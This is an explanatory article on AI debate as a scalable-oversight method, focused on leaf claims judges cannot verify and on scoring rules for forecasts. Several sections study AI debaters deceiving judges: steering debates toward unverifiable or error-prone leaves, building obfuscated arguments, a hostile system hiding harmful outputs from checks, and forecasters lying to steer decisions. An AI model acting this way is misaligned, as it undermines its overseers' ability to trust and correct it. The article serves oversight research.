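# Leaf claims that humans cannot check in AI debate: forecasts, experiments, fuzzy judgments, values and model internals

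## What is a leaf claim, and what does AI debate ask of its judge?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debates are typically recursive. The debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one they disagree on, and repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to rule on directly. That last claim is the leaf claim, named after the leaves at the ends of a branching tree, and the ruling on it settles the whole debate.

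### Why people who train AI need help with judging

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a program can test the answers, as in competitive programming, scoring is easy and exact. No such test exists for creative writing or the design of an experiment, so developers rely on labels from human experts or ratings from other AI models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, find persistent weaknesses in both. Human labels are expensive and slow down training, while model ratings vary in quality and become unreliable under adversarial pressure.

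Either way, the model learns to produce what the rater likes. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human evaluator saw.

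In a recent case from mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, largely the work of an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error. It also revised fourteen others and acknowledged that not every result came with a computer-checkable proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

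*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the task of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Debate is one of several proposed solutions, and it is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

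### The debate game

The 2018 proposal starts by ranking tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. For the easiest, a person can demonstrate the task and the machine can imitate it. For harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person can't perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. For still harder ones, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out those flaws, but its criticism may be mistaken, so somebody has to check it, and that check may also be flawed. Debate continues this process, with two systems criticising each other until the person has enough information to decide.

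Two debaters, by convention Alice and Bob, see the question, and each states an answer. Each picks its own answer, and the two may be the same, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because two systems with a shared reward could agree on false statements that sound consistent.

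The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge may well think that settles it. Alice then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches back to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure after the second statement, and again after the third, before hearing the reply.

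The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible points, replies and replies to replies about each destination. Alice would have used a better objection to Bali than the passport if one were available, so the failure of the passport objection suggests that the others would have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) says this inference requires debaters who are good at predicting which lines of argument will win. If a debater is bad at this, its defeat is only weak evidence about the arguments it overlooked.

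Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. ("Lying" here can simply mean defending a false answer.) The idea is that a false answer must survive attack at every point, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others, and they ran one small test of it. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest and a dishonest player each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was counted as winning an image if any of the nine wrong digits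 won.

### The verdict as a reward

The 2018 proposal uses debate as a training procedure. Once training is over, the system can answer a user directly, without an opponent or a judge. During training, the model debates copies of itself many times, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by self-play, and each verdict reinforces whatever the winning side did. Human judges could not read all of these debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most of them.

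A judge's mistake therefore does more damage in training, where the model learns from it, than in a courtroom, where it spoils one case. Elasky and colleagues note that endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how many mistakes a few corrupted verdicts can cause. It models debaters who do not know the judge's standard and must infer it from one verdict per round, without ever seeing the true answers. The paper constructs problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is sound, but on which *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. With *d* = 10, a hundred corrupted verdicts would cause on the order of a thousand mistakes. In ordinary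 online learning, where the learner sees labels, a hundred bad labels cause about a hundred mistakes plus smaller terms. These are worst-case constructions, and actual training may go better, but they suggest that one cannot assume a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a model that is right 99% of the time.

### Counting primes with one test

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how recursion saves the judge work. Testing whether a single number is prime is quick, but counting all the primes below a large number is slow, because each binary digit added to that number doubles the candidates.

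The numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, the rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob to name a half where her count is wrong. They then repeat this on that half.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
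| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 3 | 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 4 | 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 |

The remaining leaf claim is "9 is prime". The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, so Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is also false and Bob can attack it. If Alice had said six and divided it truthfully at every step, Bob could not have won.

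The judge has checked four additions and tested one number, while a direct count would have required testing sixteen. This difference grows quickly with the size of the problem. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, compared with more than 10³⁰ tests for a direct count.

Now suppose the judge wrongly believes that 9 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers. Bob can attack Alice's honest count of six, steer the debate through the same four ranges, and win at the leaf. A judge who errs on one number in sixteen can get the total wrong more often than one time in sixteen, because the debaters choose where the debate ends and a dishonest one will steer it toward the error. The digit experiment shows some sign of this. The classifier's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8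 and 9.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

The prime-counting game is one instance of a theorem in the 2018 paper: for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long the computation runs. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

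The proof writes a debate over a question *q* as the formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on, until the judge H returns yes. H is an algorithm chosen to fit the problem, so its ruling is correct by construction. The theorem therefore assumes that every leaf verdict is right, and it is not evidence that a human judge's verdicts will be.

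It also assumes that the debaters are skilled. Lechner and colleagues object that even if a winning strategy for the true answer exists, a model in training may not find it. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

### Debates that narrow to one claim

Debates between people narrowed less neatly than debates about counting primes. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form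 debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation back to the strongest part of the case.

The team responded by making the narrowing compulsory. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, within a 250-character limit. Each then raises objections to the other's argument. A debater can either cede an objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it, which stakes the game on the objection being wrong. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the others are dropped. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge compares the last claim with and without the objection to it and decides which version is more accurate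 and helpful. The debater who wins this final round wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues also use primes as their example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says there are eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five or four up to 10, and in the last, whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The word "between" still left room for evasion, but a debater can pin down such wording by questioning an earlier copy of the opponent (cross-examination). The rules also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is entirely honest, so any claim on which both agree can stand. Barnes and colleagues chose this design because they expected judging one very small claim to carry over to unfamiliar subjects better than comparing two large arguments.

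At first the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as the most cautious test. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a later version in which a debater gives up a small part of its score for the right to choose, which discourages endless detours. By then the researchers had also found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that neither side knew which step was false. They call this an obfuscated argument. It can make a debate fail even if the judge would rule correctly on every leaf, because the honest debater cannot find the false one.

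In the structured format, the judge does not have to master the subject, look for flaws or weigh one whole case against another. The judge only has to rule on one narrow claim, but the ruling may have to be very reliable. When Barnes and Christiano drew up part of an honest argument for one of the physics questions, the widest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Such a small gap matters when a conclusion depends on many claims. If thirty independent claims must all be true and each is 96% likely, the conclusion has a probability of about 29%.

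Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a key assumption of their case for debate, meaning that human judges, or models imitating them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. OpenAI's 2018 public announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate*, said that people might judge badly even after debaters had narrowed their dispute to the simplest facts. Sometimes even an intelligent, careful judge cannot decide because there is no evidence to examine. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals it. A judge can face much the same problem with a forecast or a claim about what goes on inside an AI system.

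## Which claims can a judge not check, and why does it matter?

The remark about the coin comes from a passage on questions too large to show to a judge, such as a ten-gigapixel image of the sky. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of such a question, provided they cannot fake what they reveal. Often they don't need to reveal anything. In a game the researchers tried informally, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may show the judge one pixel. Alice can claim that a certain pixel is green without showing it. If she is lying, Bob can show the judge that pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can believe her. Alice has a reason to be honest because she could be caught. A debater who lies about a coin that nobody will ever uncover can't be caught this way, so the judge has only the claims of two debaters who both want to win.

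A judge may be unable to check a claim for several reasons. If the claim is a forecast, the event may not have happened yet. If it depends on an experiment, the experiment might take a month to run. If it is about a debater's own internals, the debater may know the answer but have no way to prove it. If it is a value or a fuzzy judgment, there may be no fact to discover, only a decision about what standard to apply. These cases differ in whether there is a fact independent of the judge, when somebody could learn it and what that would take, and who could learn it.

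### One debate, five possible leaves

Later sections also use the following example, in which the city, the vaccine and the studies are invented. A city is deciding whether to add a new vaccine against dengue, a viral disease that mosquitoes spread, to its school vaccination programme. Two AI systems debate the question, with Alice in favour and Bob against. The debate can end on any of the leaves below, depending on which subclaims they dispute.

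| Leaf claim | Is there a fact independent of the judge? | When could somebody know it, and at what cost? | Who could know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast:** cases will fall by at least 30% within two years | Yes | After two years of waiting, if the city starts the programme | Anyone with the case records |
| **Unrun experiment:** one dose protects as well as two | Yes | After a long and expensive trial | Anyone who can read and trust the trial |
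| **Fuzzy judgment:** three observational studies are strong enough to act on | Partly | Now, with expert time, though experts may still disagree | Specialists more easily than laypeople |
| **Value question:** first doses should go to the poorest district, though they would prevent more cases elsewhere | Disputed | No wait or experiment would settle it by itself | Perhaps nobody has special access |
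| **Claim about internals:** the maker's name in the prompt did not affect my advice | Yes | Possibly now, by testing the model | People with access to the model, and perhaps the model itself |

The evidence needed to check the forecast and the one-dose claim does not exist yet. Checking the one-dose claim requires a trial that gives some children one dose and others two. The forecast describes what will happen if the city vaccinates, so it can be checked by waiting, but only if the city goes ahead. If Bob wins and the city declines, nobody will ever see the outcome, so a mistaken verdict can keep the city from getting the evidence that would have corrected it.

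The claim about the three studies is harder to classify. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. The observational studies raise the same kind of difficulty, because the city has to decide how much the experience of places with different mosquitoes and different children reveals about its own. Splitting such a question into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole,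 but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in AI alignment research.

The district question may have no hidden answer. Buhl and colleagues exclude such value judgments from their safety case, which covers only technical questions about AI research. Irving and colleagues grant that someone can trust debate on questions about cats and dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions, because people may hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment despite arguments against it. This worry assumes that a moral sentiment can be mistaken, which is itself part of the dispute.

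Some claims that aren't about a model's internals may also be knowable to an AI but not to a judge. Buhl and colleagues point out that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. An AI system trained on decades of outbreak records might predict dengue well but be unable to explain its prediction in steps a judge could follow. Alice could then be right about the 30% but have no way to show the judge why.

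All five leaves differ from an obfuscated argument, whose steps the judge could check one by one.

### Measuring a truth or defining it

A judge's verdict can measure a truth that is independent of it, but sometimes the judge's considered verdict defines the truth. A ruling on the dengue forecast can be wrong, because the outcome doesn't depend on the ruling. When a country's highest court rules on what a contract means, there may be no further fact that could make the ruling wrong.

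Formal work on debate often assumes that the human judge defines what is correct. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) motivate their work with the drafting of a law or a long contract. Every passage has to be correct because a misplaced comma can cost millions, and they say that "correctness is defined by human judgement." They prove that, under certain assumptions, two competing AI systems can convince a much weaker verifier of the correct result of any polynomial-time computation. The verifier asks the human only a fixed number of questions, however long the contract is.

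This guarantees the answer that exhaustive human judgment would have given. For a contract, that may be enough. For the forecast, the debate would correctly report what careful people expect to happen to dengue cases, but that expectation may be wrong. The human oracle in the theory can also stand for other outside feedback, such as search results or a sensor reading. The city's case records could serve as that feedback, but they will not contain the answer until two years have passed.

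Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) draw this contrast explicitly in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their own model of a person reviewing an AI's answer, every statement is true or false whatever the reviewer thinks, and the reviewer may make mistakes when checking. Their guarantees therefore need a limit on how often the reviewer makes mistakes, and each application has to supply that limit. The model excludes statements without a definite truth value, so it could include the forecast but perhaps not the district question.

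Both views can also appear in one paper. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols that use one AI system instead of two. They write that human judgment dictates whether a passage of a contract is correct, but also that human judgment is prone to error. They therefore look at computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If a judge's actual verdict defined correctness, it could not be wrong. The two statements are consistent if correctness instead means the verdict the judge would reach with enough time and information, because a tired judge may reach a different one.

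Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer of several people, which helps against slips of this kind but not against a mistake that all the judges share. If the judges' verdicts also define correctness, nobody can point to anything else to show that the judges were wrong.

In the vaccine debate, the forecast, the one-dose claim and the claim about the maker's name all need a judge who measures. The district question may need one who defines. The claim about the studies needs a judge who does both, because whether the researchers compared similar groups of children is a matter of fact, but how much risk of being wrong the city should accept is partly for the city to decide.

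### What wrong verdicts teach

If the judge cannot check the leaf but has to name a winner anyway, the verdict still becomes a reward. The effect on training depends on how the verdict relates to the truth. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for a grader who marks single answers as right or wrong. They take the share of right answers that the grader accepts, subtract the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and call the difference J. A perfect grader has J = 1. In their simplified model of a common training method, the proportion *p* of wrong answers that the system gives to a question changes at the rate

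dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor other than J is positive as long as the system gives some right and some wrong answers, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. J is then 0.3, and wrong answers die out. When half the answers are wrong, the formula gives about 30% of the speed under a perfect judge. A judge who tosses a coin accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero and training favors neither. If a judge accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and wrong answers spread until they take over. Rad and colleagues also trained a small language model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when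 J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. The formula supports this view as long as the verdicts carry some information. Verdicts on a hidden coin carry none, so collecting more of them does not help. Lechner and colleagues derived much greater damage from a few corrupted verdicts, but they used worst-case constructions. The basic model here assumes instead that the grader errs at fixed rates, whatever answers the system produces.

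That assumption suits a program that tests code better than it suits a debate, because debaters influence which claim reaches the judge.

### Steering towards the judge's weak spots

Even if the judge guesses without bias, a losing debater can improve their chances by moving the debate to a claim the judge cannot check. Irving and colleagues expect this in debates with a simple win or loss. They compare it to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. Suppose Bob is defending a false answer and wins only 10% of the debates that end on a leaf the judge can check, such as what a published study reported. The judge has to guess about the two-year forecast, so Bob wins half of the debates that end there. If he can move half of all debates to the forecast, his overall win rate rises from 10% to 30%, and training then rewards him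 for changing the subject. In experiments by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest human debaters found a similar tactic without any training, steering the conversation away from the weak parts of their argument.

Predictable errors attract debaters even more strongly. For example, a judge might be too easily impressed by large observational studies. This judge has a J of 0.8 on ordinary leaves but −0.4 on leaves about such studies, because the misleading studies happen to be the largest. If 5% of debates end on such a leaf, the average J is 0.74. If the debaters learn to end two thirds of their debates there, the average falls to zero, even though the judge is no worse at judging either kind of leaf. Beyond that point, the rewards favour false answers. This assumes that true and false answers end up on such leaves equally often.

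*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the problem generally, for judges who err on at most a fraction ε of the questions people normally meet. Trained debaters may still send them an "alien distribution" of questions, most of which the judges get wrong. If ε is 1%, a judge could get ten of a thousand ordinary test questions wrong and then decide most debates wrongly. Developers can see from the debates which questions the judge receives, but not which answers are wrong.

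The 2018 digit experiment provides a small measured case of this problem. Lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only lit pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, an honest player would want to show a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules did not allow it. As with the hidden coin, the lies probably succeeded because the honest player could not reveal the evidence against them.

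These problems can arise even if the AI system does not intend to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and still expect problems, because training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Buhl and colleagues consider a more hostile system, which places harmful outputs where a judge checking the leaves cannot catch them. Because they cannot tell where the judge fails, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and they rely on a setting where a few such errors would be tolerable.

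### Is it enough for one side to be more plausible?

A sceptic can object that some claims never break down into parts that a person could verify in a reasonable time. For example, a judge from the year 1800 who had to decide whether somebody played a video game this morning would first have to accept electricity, computers and the internet. Other claims need evidence more than explanation. Researchers might have to follow families for generations to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing.

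Defenders of debate reply that the judge only needs to find one side more plausible than the other, not verify every part. A full justification of electricity from what people knew in 1800 might have more steps than the universe has atoms, but a debate follows a single path through it. That path might end at whether two glass rods rubbed with silk repel each other, which the judge can test. If a claim depends on two conditions, the opponent has to attack the weaker one and cannot come back for the other. If an able opponent's best attack fails, as the passport objection to Bali did, that is evidence for the claim.

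This answer works well for claims that are merely long or unfamiliar. It does less for the one-dose claim, because that argument can't be traced down to something the judge can check, like the glass rods, until somebody runs the trial. Thinking can't reveal how a hidden coin fell, even if some defenders are right that people could understand almost any concept given a billion years to think. The reply relies on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which no longer holds when the refutation needs a fact that nobody can produce.

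The judge will still find one side more plausible, and that impression may usually be right. Suppose that among twenty comparable vaccines, fifteen protect better with two doses and five protect just as well with one. The debaters can tell which vaccines need two doses from patterns in their training data, but they cannot prove it. A judge who relies on plausibility sides with two doses every time and is right in 75% of cases. J is 1 for each of the fifteen ordinary vaccines and −1 for each of the five exceptions. Training would make the system reliably give the judge's answer for all twenty, so it would be wrong in the five cases where it could have told the judge something new.

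Experts can share a plausible mistake for decades. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, without good evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley tested for it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists judging a debate in 1880 would probably have ruled for the aether, no matter how skilled the opposing debater was.

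Irving and colleagues describe a related weakness, belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. A true argument may also depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They think debate works well above some level of judging ability, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people reach that level. If people fall short on some class of questions, the way debate fails matters: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." A judge who must always pick the more plausible side cannot report ignorance, so Irving and colleagues would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice could then win the vaccine debate by showing that nobody can yet tell whether cases will fall by 30%, unless Bob showed that somebody can.

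## Can a debate settle a forecast before the outcome is known?

Nobody knows yet whether dengue cases will fall by 30%, but Alice and Bob can still estimate the probability. Alice might say 80% and Bob 50%. To reward the better estimate without guessing, the judge could wait for the outcome, compare their estimates with those of other forecasters, look for contradictions in what they say, or trust whichever debater has the better record.

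### Waiting for the outcome

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If cases do fall by 30%, Alice's 0.8 costs her (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Bob's 0.5 costs him 0.25. If they don't, Alice loses 0.64 and Bob again loses 0.25. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Their expected losses are then:

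- Alice: 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22
- Bob: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25

Alice does better because her forecast is off by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.2. In general, if the true chance is *p*, a forecast *q* has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 expects the lowest loss, 0.21, by forecasting 0.7.

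This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) defines such a rule as one under which people maximise their expected payoff by giving their true estimate. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of q would have an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4q when the true chance is 0.7. The best forecast would then be 100%, so training on that rule would teach a model to exaggerate.

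Rewarding only the winner of a debate has a similar defect. If the debater with the lower Brier score wins, Alice beats Bob's 0.5 whenever cases fall, which happens 70% of the time, whether she says 0.51 or 0.99, so she has no reason to say 0.7. Scoring each debater by the opponent's loss minus their own fixes this. The game stays zero-sum, and because Alice can't change Bob's loss, she does best by reporting what she believes.

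All of this depends on knowing the outcome, but training needs rewards long before the city's two years are up. Some outcomes are much further away, such as the number of people pandemics will kill over the next century, an example from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Rare events are also difficult because the scores barely separate good forecasts from bad ones. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected score is only 0.000081 worse than that of a forecaster who says 0.1%. If the disaster is irreversible, the score may also come too late to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that it is hard to find early signs that could stand in for such long-run outcomes.

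### Forecasts that influence the decision

Because nobody can score the dengue forecast unless the city vaccinates, a forecaster may have a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 for a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. To adapt their example to the city, suppose Alice is the only adviser and believes that a 30% fall has a 50% chance with the vaccine and a 25% chance without it. If she says so, the city vaccinates, and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she claims that the vaccine gives only a 20% chance, the city declines it. Her false forecast is then never scored, and her honest forecast of 25% has an expected loss of only 0.1875. Lying lowers her expected loss because the outcome is easier to predict without the vaccine.

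A forecaster may also lie to get paid for private information. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that uses a decision market to choose between solar and wind power. Experts in this market earn money by improving on the previous forecast. The market's forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. One expert knows that solar's chance is really one third and agrees with the market about wind. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast didn't change. If the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company builds solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

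Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give strict incentives for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option that is never taken would expect the same scores for any report, so no scoring rule could make honesty the best choice for both. Their solution is for the decision maker to choose at random and divide each score by the probability of the option taken. If the city follows the better forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, it multiplies the scores from the opposite choices by 20. Alice's expected total is then the same as if the city could observe both futures. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded and the unlikely ones count for more, students will prepare for all of them.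 Random audits by experiment use the same principle.

The drawback is that the city must sometimes do what it believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) criticises this inefficiency and proposes mechanisms that avoid it. Lowering the 5% to 0.1% would make these choices rarer, but the city would have to multiply the rare scores by a thousand, and a model would need a huge number of examples to learn from them.

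Debate may offer an easier solution because it already has two forecasters. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives each forecaster their own score minus the other's and has the decision maker use the more hopeful forecast for each option. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the chances are 50% with the vaccine and 25% without. If Alice says 20% for the vaccine and Bob says 50%, the city vaccinates anyway, and Alice's expected loss is 0.34 against Bob's 0.25. Even if she could steer the city towards the more predictable option, she would gain nothing, because Bob could predict it just as easily. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and both forecasters are honest about that option. In a toy environment, training on this zero-sum score could also remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

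The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true odds, which is a demanding assumption for a new vaccine. The city also has to wait two years for the score. The scheme doesn't cover every way a forecast can influence the world. A warning of a bad dengue season may lead people to empty the water containers where mosquitoes breed, and so make the warning false. For settings of this general kind, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that the only proper scoring rules are those that give the same score whatever the forecaster says. Useful rules exist only under further assumptions, for instance about how the forecast leads to the decision.

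### Scoring against other forecasters

If the outcome is not available, forecasts can be scored against other people's forecasts instead. In reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and accurate can best predict its median by making the most accurate forecast they can.

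Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing any research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths. All three can win by saying zero, and none of them gains by deviating alone. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the research, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language has reason to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

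The method did well in an experiment with checkable questions. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for a prize for the best Brier scores, a second (the reciprocal group) competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The Brier group did slightly better on a second measure that used each participant's whole range of estimates. The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure, so the reciprocal group was trying to match a panel more accurate than itself. There may be no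 such panel for a question beyond all existing expertise.

A second study tried reciprocal scoring on questions nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives eleven COVID-19 policies and two combinations of them would save. The teams did not communicate, yet their policy rankings for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. The rankings may still have been good, since a team can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge which measures work best. However, two independent teams of experienced forecasters can evidently share a large error, which reciprocal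 scoring would not have penalised.

Prediction markets can use a similar stand-in. In the design that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a new probability. After each report the market closes with some small probability. The final forecast, which draws on everyone's information, then takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each of the others receives

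r · ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

where *q* is that person's forecast, *q′* the one before it and *r* the final one. If Alice raises the dengue forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market closes at 0.75, she earns about 0.12. If it closes at 0.4, she loses about 0.17.

The flat fee exists because someone near the end could otherwise profit by swaying the final forecaster. Two confident forecasts that agree score better than two hesitant ones, so that person can gain by pushing the final forecast towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive shrinks as more people with independent information come in between. If each person privately receives a clue that is right 70% of the time, the paper's bound implies that the final forecast Alice expects can differ from her own belief by at most about 8 percentage points after 20 more people, and by less than one after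 50.

Honesty is an equilibrium only if the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have private information that is independent once the outcome is given. Copies of one AI model are likely to start from the same beliefs, but their information will often not be independent in this way. Fifty copies do not have fifty separate chances of noticing the untranslated article if it was missing from their shared training data.

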